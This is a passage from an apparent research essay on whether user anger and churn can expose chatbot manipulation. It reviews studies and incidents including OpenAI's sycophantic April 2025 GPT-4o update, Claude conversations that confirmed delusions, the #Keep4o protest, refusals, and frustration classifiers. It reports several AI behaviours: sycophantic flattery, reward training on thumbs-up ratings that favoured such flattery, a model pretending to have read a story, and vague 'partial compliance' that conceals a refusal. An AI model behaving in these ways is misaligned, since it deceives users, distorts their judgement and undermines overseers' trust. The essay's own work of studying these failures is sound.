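However, the non-sycophantic replies told people that they were in the wrong, which few people enjoy hearing. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer endorsement to criticism, but not necessarily that they prefer sycophancy to a tactful answer that explains the other person's point of view. Participants also only stated an intention to return, and the study did not track whether they did.

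It's also debatable whether sycophancy counts as manipulation. Some of it is arguably just kind, such as telling a nervous speaker that their talk will go well. But manipulation exploits a weakness or bypasses a person's judgement, and the wish to be in the right is a weakness that most of us share. The sycophantic replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which a user needs in order to judge a quarrel. That makes at least some sycophancy manipulative, even if it doesn't feel like pressure.

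The behaviour also seems to be common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

### What Claude's users approved of

Participants in an experiment spend a few minutes with a chatbot and have little reason to care about it. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

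The study measured disempowerment, which covers more than manipulation. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for three forms:

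- **Reality distortion potential.** A moderate case is a chatbot that backs up a questionable belief. A severe case is one that confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** In a moderate case, the user regularly asks the chatbot to decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user trusts only its moral guidance.
- **Action distortion potential.** In a moderate case, the user often asks what to do about significant decisions. In a severe case, they hand over many decisions across different parts of their life.

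One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation moderate when a person would call it mild, and most of the analysis depends on that distinction.

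Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

In the cases the researchers examined closely, users had usually invited the influence. They asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", accepted the answer and came back to ask again. They rarely pushed back when the chatbot passed moral judgement on people in their lives, and only somewhat more often when it told them what to do. We would expect this from reactance theory, since a person who asks to be told what to do has voluntarily given up the freedom to decide and has no reason to defend it.

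The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They calculated the positivity rate, the share of ratings that were thumbs up. This rate was higher for interactions with each of the three forms of disempowerment potential than for rated interactions overall. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so a tendency to rate some subjects more favourably doesn't explain it.

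### Regret that comes later

Some users did come to resent the influence. The researchers found people who had sent a message Claude had drafted, typically to a romantic partner, a relative or an ex, and then regretted it. Some felt the message had not really come from them, or wished they had trusted their own instincts. Others blamed Claude directly, with words like "you made me do stupid things". The proposal is meant to find angry replies like these, in which users say quite precisely what the chatbot did.

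Signs of actual action distortion are also uncommon, appearing in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The researchers looked more closely at 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. If that was most of them, visible signs of harm appeared in only about 2%. This is not a hit rate, because many of the other users may have been happy with the messages they sent. But some will have regretted a message without returning to tell Claude, so the researchers treat their estimates as a lower limit.

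Ratings were well below the baseline in conversations with signs of actual action distortion. As evidence that negative feedback is a useful signal, this is partly circular, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and users who express regret can be expected to give fewer thumbs up.

In the feedback data, conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief had a positivity rate above the baseline. Such signs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

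The difference may depend on how quickly people find out that something has gone wrong. Someone who sends an ill-judged message to an ex can get a hurtful reply within minutes. Someone who comes to believe in a secret surveillance operation may never get such clear evidence of a mistake, and may be grateful to the chatbot for seeming to uncover it. One summary of these cases quotes the phrase "you've opened my eyes".

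Some of these users also cancelled subscriptions because of what they had come to believe. It's unclear which subscriptions these were, but the example shows another way a cancellation can mislead. A person may cancel because they believe a distortion, rather than because they have seen through it.

### Who gives the ratings

All of this feedback comes from people who chose to give it, which can skew the results. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 distorting ones, each with a different user, and that 700 users in each group are satisfied and 300 are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied users rate 10% of their conversations in both groups. Satisfied users rate 5% of the ordinary conversations but 10% of the distorting ones, because those were more emotional.

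| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| Distorting conversations | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The distorting conversations look much more popular, although users were equally satisfied with both kinds. The bias could just as easily run in the other direction if people who feel uneasy about a personal conversation prefer to close it without rating it. Sharma and colleagues' finding therefore shows that people who rate distorting conversations tend to approve of them, but not that users in general do, or that the same people would have disliked a less distorting answer.

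Self-selection also makes trends hard to read. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Claude may have changed, users may have become more comfortable confiding in it, or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes. If fewer people gave a thumbs down over code that didn't run, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if nothing about them had changed.

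Still, the result is evidence against a strong version of the proposal. As the researchers point out, if disempowerment potential were obvious and unpleasant to users, they should have given worse ratings. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in experiments that avoided this selection problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots.

### Whether a preference model would help

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which learns from human judgements to predict which of several replies people would prefer. If people like being told what they want to hear, this training could make chatbots do it more. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude has this effect.

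The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies for each, and another model judged which were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result.

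Suppose half of the possible replies to a conversation are disempowering, and N is 4. A preference model that always avoided such replies would let one through only if all four were disempowering:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

A preference model that always favoured them would pick one about 94% of the time, while an indifferent model would pick one 50% of the time for any N.

Selecting more strongly with the real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor raised it much. This is a better result than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but a developer who relied on this preference model would not remove the behaviour. The researchers had picked the conversations to provoke such replies, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. The judging was also noisy, and they caution that the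 true effect may be smaller than they measured.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users liked the update but testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI had to decide which group to heed. The company described what happened in two public statements, the fuller of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

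Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

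Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the tests preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. A measure of churn would therefore have favoured the update. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and employees had set up a discussion channel about the problem.

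OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by a user who had pitched a business idea involving excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT advised them to put $30,000 into. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of absurd, unearned praise and concluded, "That's manipulation."

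By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up. It later explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

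This is probably the best real example in favour of the proposal. Public irritation exposed within about two days a problem that the ratings, usage data and standard evaluations had all missed. People also identified the problem correctly: they complained about flattery, and some called it manipulation.

The complaints may have worked when the tests did not partly because more people were involved. Suppose one user in 10,000 found the flattery bad enough to complain about in public. A test with 20,000 users would include two such people, and their opinions would barely affect the average. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if all of them received the update, 50,000 would complain at the same rate. A few would write something funny enough for thousands of people to share. An auditor who reads individual complaints may therefore learn more than one who tracks the average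 level of anger.

The complaints don't fit the theory of reactance very well, though. ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe didn't obviously threaten anyone's freedom. People seem to have felt insulted or amused, and some were testing how far the flattery would go. Those who complained had also used the previous version and could notice a sudden change, while someone who started using ChatGPT that weekend had nothing to compare it with.

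The people who noticed the flattery were probably not the people it harmed most. A user who invents a ridiculous business idea to test the chatbot is unlikely to invest in it, but a user who believes in a bad idea and has savings to put into it might well have given the same reply a thumbs up.

The complaints led OpenAI to reverse the latest increase in sycophancy but not an earlier one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company still made the March version the default again for hundreds of millions of people because it didn't want to lose the improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

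An earlier warning came from delighted users. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and who wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the company's strategy chief later said that the messages had put the new behaviour "on our radar". Searching for unusually intense gratitude might have found these emails, which a search for angry users would have missed.

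## Anger that manipulation did not cause

An auditor who searches for angry users will also find many who have not been manipulated by a chatbot. People get angry at chatbots that refuse requests, give wrong answers or go offline, and at the companies that run them. Anger at losing a familiar model is the hardest kind to exclude, because it can be genuine reactance.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

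In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn in April. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes, and a post could receive more than one. About 41% of the posts received at least one code. The table leaves out two codes that rarely appeared.

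| What the post expressed | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as more than a tool | 33.0% |
| Treating it as a companion | 22.5% |
| A one-sided emotional bond | 21.9% |
| Feeling valued or understood | 9.6% |
| Relief from loneliness | 7.4% |
| Help with work | 3.7% |
| Using it in place of human company | 1.8% |
| Sharing private details with it | 1.3% |

Lai also reports two broader themes. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. The codebook assigns the most common code to the attachment theme, but that code appears in more than 27% of posts, so the attachment figure must leave it out.

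One user said a companion called Rui could not survive the loss of GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. None of the ten codes describes a chatbot pressuring or tricking anyone. The researchers built the codes from the posts, so complaints about that behaviour were probably rare.

Lai examined loss of choice separately, by searching posts for words about losing a choice, ranging from "suddenly changed" through "no option" to "forced", and for words about rights, such as "consent" and "democracy". Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used words about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, the share was 51.6%. Words about grief and betrayal were not reliably linked to loss of choice.

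Lai concludes that the forced switch helped to turn private grievances into a protest about rights. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 51.6% figure represents 16 posts. Some phrases may also have counted as both lost choice and rights language, since "removed without consent" is an example of the first and "consent" is an example of the second. The keyword search also missed most of the relevant posts. Its published accuracy figures imply that human readers found some loss of choice in about 660 posts, while the keywords picked out about 83.

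The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the study can't show how many users were angry.

### Reactance to a company's decision

The protest fits Brehm's theory better than April's complaints about flattery did. Users had been free to choose a model, and when OpenAI took that freedom away, they angrily demanded it back. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared the company to a "tyrant parent". Lai did not measure reactance directly but considers the pattern consistent with it.

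Users could react this way even if GPT-5 said nothing manipulative, because the threat to their freedom came from a decision by its developer. Even a perfect test for reactance would therefore raise a false alarm about manipulation. The test could show that users felt their freedom was threatened, but the auditor would still have to find out what threatened it.

Much of the anger was mixed with grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. These were the arrival of GPT-5 and Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, which came after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum. Users wrote that their chatbot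 was "gone" or had become "someone else".

Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on word counts rather than diagnoses, and people who post in these forums are probably more attached than the average user. But the distress seems to have been real, and a company would be wrong to dismiss it just because manipulation did not cause it.

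The Replika update shows that two measures of anger can contradict each other. In the Google Play reviews described earlier, complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour fell after Replika restricted sexual features. On Reddit, the share of negative posts nearly tripled after the same kind of restriction. An auditor who read only one of these sources would have concluded that the chatbot had improved or worsened depending on which one they read.

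According to Boles, GPT-5 was colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. If so, a change that reduced one form of manipulation also made users angrier. We can't attribute all of the anger to this change, because users also complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for work.

Users may also be wrong about what has changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored 2,100 replies. Users had said the newer models lacked empathy, but the empathy scores had not changed. The balance between caution and engagement had changed, including how readily the models gave advice and how early they detected a crisis. The study tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, so users of the full version may have had a different experience. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume angry users have correctly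 identified what is bothering them.

Earlier manipulation may still have caused some of this anger. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that GPT-4o's sycophancy and compelling persona may have led to deeper attachments than its developers intended. Some users' protests therefore seem to be late evidence about GPT-4o. This makes the raw signal even more misleading, because the anger appears in the records just as the new model arrives, and an auditor who compared the two models' anger rates would wrongly blame the new one.

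Several clues can help to separate anger at a lost model from anger at manipulation:

- **The demand.** Someone who has lost a model asks for it back, while someone whose chatbot won't accept a goodbye asks it to stop.
- **The timing.** Anger at a replacement starts on the release date and affects people regardless of what the new model has said to them.
- **The model's behaviour.** Giving both models the same prompts can show whether the new one is in fact more manipulative.

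The target of the anger is a less useful clue. Nearly half of the replies in Lai's collection went to the accounts of Sam Altman or OpenAI, but people on X couldn't have replied to GPT-5. In a chat window, users may have only the chatbot to direct their anger at.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the protest, separates complaints about the removal of GPT-4o from complaints about safety mechanisms and routing, which can change how the chatbot behaves while it remains available. An auditor could usefully make the same distinction, since the second group of complaints is about how the system behaves now.

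### Refusals

A refusal restricts what a user can do with a chatbot, so some of the anger it causes is probably reactance too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight replies each while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive. For a request for classic jokes, for example, the harmless motive was to compile a coffee-table book and the malicious one was to offend people. The chatbot either answered fully or refused in one of four ways.

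People rated every kind of refusal worse than a full answer, and rated a flat "I can't answer that" worst. They also reacted more negatively to refusals when playing the malicious user than when playing the harmless one, so the refusals a safety team would most want were the least popular. However, the participants were only acting, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in character.

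People disliked partial compliance less than any other kind of refusal. Zheng and colleagues use the term for a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague and never admits to withholding anything. It lowered people's ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. An auditor who scored chatbots by user anger would therefore favour partial compliance over an honest refusal, even though partial compliance conceals the refusal and is arguably closer to manipulation.

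People may even prefer a false answer to a refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The answers were a mix of true and false, and the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a reason, depending on the group.

Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, yet found them much more satisfying than refusals, by roughly one and a half points on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare:

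| Satisfaction with refusals, from 1 to 5 | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance. The reasons were also very short; one was that the chatbot had found conflicting information. Participants had not chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers, so they might have been less forgiving of a false answer about their own medication. The study measured satisfaction, and a dissatisfied user is not necessarily angry.

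Personality mattered here, as it does for reactance. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to chatbots that refused to answer, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company whose users dislike uncertainty would therefore lose more in user ratings by making its chatbot honest.

Reactions to a refusal may soften with time. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about cases in which a chatbot had refused to help. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants rated the short-term effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. Users gave lower ratings than professionals (3.64 against 4.07). Participants judged written scenarios, most of them drawn from bad experiences that people had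 reported, and the study did not follow users over time. But if the pattern is real, a measure based on the user's next message will make refusals look worse than they turn out to be.

Auditors can fairly easily tell refusals from manipulation in the records by reading what the chatbot said just before the user got angry. They can also check what the user did next. Rephrasing a question suggests that the chatbot had refused to answer it, while saying goodbye for a third time suggests that the chatbot was trying to keep the user from leaving.

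### Warnings, reminders and age limits

Protective messages do not have to annoy people. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that marked possible problems in the chatbot's replies, such as flattery or overconfidence. In the week when users could see the warnings, the extension flagged about 44% of replies, yet participants found it useful and minimally disruptive.

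The participants had agreed to install the tool, though, and the researchers paid them up to $100 for completing the main study. They could also ignore a warning or pause the tool, so it hardly threatened their freedom. Users might well react differently to a reminder that interrupts a conversation and can't be switched off.

There seem to be no experiments on reminders to take a break from a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Cox and colleagues, who found that polite advice made people less angry than direct orders. They warn that polite messages may also be so unsurprising that users lose interest. If users stopped reading break reminders, the reminders would not anger them but would also fail to get them to take breaks.

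*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, reports an argument by researchers including Celeste Campos-Castillo that many people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human. A reminder would tell them nothing new, and it could sadden someone who already wishes their companion were a person. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests that some users will be upset by the fact that the chatbot isn't human, without feeling that the reminder threatens their freedom.

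Warnings can also change how people see a chatbot without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Participants talked about a personal dispute with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat their actions as justified. The only difference between groups was the banner above the chat: there was no banner, one saying that the chatbot was an AI, one warning of sycophancy, or one that also described the harm sycophancy can do. As the title indicates, the labels changed people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them. An auditor who relied on users' impressions could therefore record a change in manipulation when the company had only changed a banner.

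Age limits cause both anger and churn. Character.ai banned users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots died by suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". The company knows which accounts it has restricted, so it can count these losses separately. Adults who leave because they object to proving their age will be harder to identify.

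Some users leave a platform to protect their relationship with an AI companion from a new safety measure. The people Lee and colleagues surveyed and interviewed found model updates and new guardrails more disruptive to their AI relationships than public opinion or their own social circles. Some responded by recreating their companion on another company's platform. The first company would record a lost customer, although the user was devoted to the companion and trying to keep it.

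### Wrong answers, outages and a boycott

Ordinary faults also make people angry. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, paraphrases posts by users who panicked during an outage, got nonsense from a model that had worked the day before, or chose one model and received another. These faults leave independent evidence, such as error logs, a failed task or a record of which model answered.

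A few cases are less clear. One user reported that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. This is deceptive, and the user might reasonably call it manipulation, but it could also be an ordinary false answer. The auditor would need to check whether the pretence kept the user in the conversation or affected a decision.

Even a price cut can cause churn. In another of the paraphrased posts, a user complained that people had cancelled their subscriptions and then regretted it, because OpenAI had announced that GPT-4o would be free for everyone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also list failed payments and lost devices among the reasons people lose a companion. If a bank declines a card, the subscription can end without the user deciding to cancel. When a price rises, the auditor can compare customers who faced the new price with those whose price had not yet changed.

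The clearest documented case of churn unrelated to manipulation came in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the US military's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had blacklisted OpenAI's rival Anthropic for refusing a similar deal on ethical grounds. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% the next day, 28 February, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* adds that US downloads fell by 13%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% and that Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app.

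IBTimes UK contrasts the jump with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". This figure is probably the usual daily change in the number of uninstalls. It can't be the share of users ChatGPT normally loses each day, since it would then lose about 94% of them in a month (1 – 0.91³⁰).

None of these reports attributes the anger to anything the chatbot said to its users, and Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. Yet an automatic monitor that tracked only uninstalls and reviews would have issued its strongest alert of the year because of a military contract. An auditor could have checked whether people who had recently received a suspicious reply left at a higher rate than people who had not, since a boycott should affect both groups about equally.

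### When protecting users raises the anger rate

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month. In 400 of them, it answers a goodbye with a manipulative message, and 15% of those users reply angrily, which is about the rate in the farewell experiment. Another 300 users get angry about wrong answers and outages. The developer then removes the manipulative farewells and makes the chatbot decline 500 risky requests that it used to grant. If 30% of the people it refuses reply angrily, the totals are:

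| Cause of angry replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative farewells | 60 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong answers and outages | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 360 | 450 |

Angry replies have risen by 25%, although the manipulation has stopped. A regulator who ranked chatbots by total angry replies would penalise the developer for this improvement and favour a rival that kept its manipulative farewells and granted every request. Churn could mislead in the same way if some of the refused users cancelled.

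The 150 refusals that angered users still deserve attention, because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests and people who seek help in distress can experience a refusal as abandonment. Someone has to read a sample of those conversations to estimate how many of the refusals protected anyone.

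## Reading anger from chat records

A popular chatbot has far more conversations than anyone can read, so an auditor needs software to find the angry replies. Turning a conversation into a data point takes four steps:

1. The auditor picks out suspect chatbot messages, such as pleas in reply to a goodbye, along with plain goodbyes for comparison. She takes the user's next message in each case.
2. A classifier, which could be a word list or a language model, decides whether that message is angry.
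3. The classifier or a human reader decides what the user is angry about.
4. The auditor compares how often users got angry at the chatbot after suspect messages and after plain ones.

An audit should start from the chatbot's messages. An auditor who starts from angry replies will find manipulative messages that angered people, but she won't learn how many others got a calm reply or no reply.

### Three replies to the same plea

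Imagine a user who has spent the evening complaining about a landlord and then says goodnight. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely. Here are three invented answers:

| The user's reply | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| "I already said goodnight." | Irritation with the chatbot |
| "I hate that man. He's a liar and a thief and I'm still furious." | Anger at the landlord |
| "Nooo you evil thing, I hate you, I have work at seven haha" | Playful protest |

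General sentiment analysis sorts text into positive and negative. A simple version that counts negative words would rate the second and third replies as hostile and the first as neutral, although only the first is the kind the auditor is looking for. A language model that processes the whole conversation should do better, because the earlier messages show who "that man" is and that the user had already said goodnight. Playfulness is harder to identify, even for people. The participant who told a pleading chatbot that it was "going to stop existing lol" could have been angry, amused or both.

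*EmoWOZ* (2021), a collection of conversations with systems that do things like book hotels, labels emotions by whether the system, the user or an outside event caused them, whether they are positive or negative, and whether the user is polite. *A Unified Approach to Emotion Detection and Task-Oriented Dialogue Modeling* (2024) gives the example of a user who is disappointed that their favourite restaurant is unavailable. This disappointment gets a different label from annoyance at the system.

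*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) objects that these labels can classify polite frustration as "apologetic". This would be a serious problem with companion chatbots, because a user who writes "Sorry, I really have to go" for the third time may well be frustrated.

### Frustration without angry words

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of detecting frustration on 555 real conversations with a system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Three of the company's experts had labelled each conversation, marking about a third as frustrated.

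| Method | Frustrated conversations it found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults, swearing and negative words | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 96% | 74% |

The word list, which the company was using, missed nearly all of the anger. On whole conversations, the sentiment model did no better than flagging every conversation would have, partly because it counted the system's own apologies as negative feeling. GPT-4o did much better, but it also flagged 17% of the calm conversations. Even the experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

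People often showed frustration by repeating themselves, as many participants in the farewell experiment did. But all the methods tended to misclassify repeated refusals as frustration when someone was just turning down appointment times that didn't suit them.

### Resistance in counselling

The closest tool for detecting reactance itself comes from counselling, where clients sometimes push back against a counsellor's suggestions or avoid them. In *RECAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect this resistance in Chinese text-based counselling. Annotators with master's-level training in psychology labelled 23,930 client messages as collaboration or one of 13 kinds of resistance, taking into account what the counsellor had just said.

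In the paper's running example, a client often argues with her husband, and the counsellor suggests finding a good moment for a calm talk. Her possible replies include:

- "Is 'just communicate' the only trick you therapists have?" (discounting)
- "I just don't want to try that method." (unwillingness)
- "Can we not talk about this today?" (limit setting)
- "Okay..." (minimum talk)

A search for anger might catch the first of these and would certainly miss the last. RECAP found about 90% of the resistant messages, and about 90% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o, given no examples, found only 63%, though newer general models may do better. RECAP still missed some subtle cases, such as a client who responded to a recommendation to meditate with "Maybe only the methods that suit me will work".

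Resistance is broader than reactance. A client who blames her husband or despairs of ever changing counts as resistant, even if she feels no threat to her freedom. The label "controlling" in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a framework for simulating difficult clients, is closer to reactance. It applies when the client's resistance is a reaction to direct advice, reframing or agenda-setting that challenges their autonomy.

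An auditor would measure reactance better with a classifier that detects controlling resistance than with a search for insults, though clients also resist good advice. No one seems to have published a test of such a classifier on companion chatbots.

### Feedback in two large collections

People also react to ordinary chatbots without anyone asking them for a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this implicit feedback in two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat records. The researchers used five categories of feedback:

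- praising the answer;
- rephrasing the request;
- pointing out a mistake without correcting it;
- pointing out a mistake and correcting it;
- asking for something the answer left out.

The last four count as negative, but none of them requires anger. One of the paper's examples of implicit feedback is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" An auditor who treated all negative feedback as anger would count this user as angry.

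The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. In WildChat, 30 of users' 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of their 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The corresponding figures for LMSYS were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, so the LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is.

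Many users also leave no second message to analyse. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ThoughtTrace* that more than 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of LMSYS ones consist of a single message and a reply. Their own collection of 2,155 conversations shows how much the definition matters. They classified 57% of user messages as extending or building on the task and only 2.9% as attempts to redo it. The request to label the y-axis would probably count as an extension under their scheme.

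Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. Given whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Human annotators agreed quite well (a kappa of 0.70), so the task is feasible. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and current models would probably do better.

### Why the feedback was noisy for training

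The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. The table shows the scores of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat data.

| Training material | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
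|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten in response to the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because complaints often contain wishes that the original request left out. A model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may get worse at following clear instructions.

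Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a model to encourage it to keep complying with harmful requests. A company that rewarded a model for praise would be rewarding this compliance, much as thumbs-up ratings favoured some conversations that could distort users' judgement.

Refusals explained little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether or not the user complained. In collections like these, an auditor therefore has less reason to worry that anger about refusals will obscure signs of manipulation.

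### What users know and models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than these results suggest and blame the usual way of judging it. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model write four spoiled versions of each, for example by swapping cause and effect. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the 2,000 spoiled answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat collections.

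| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled answers, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Spoiled answers, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

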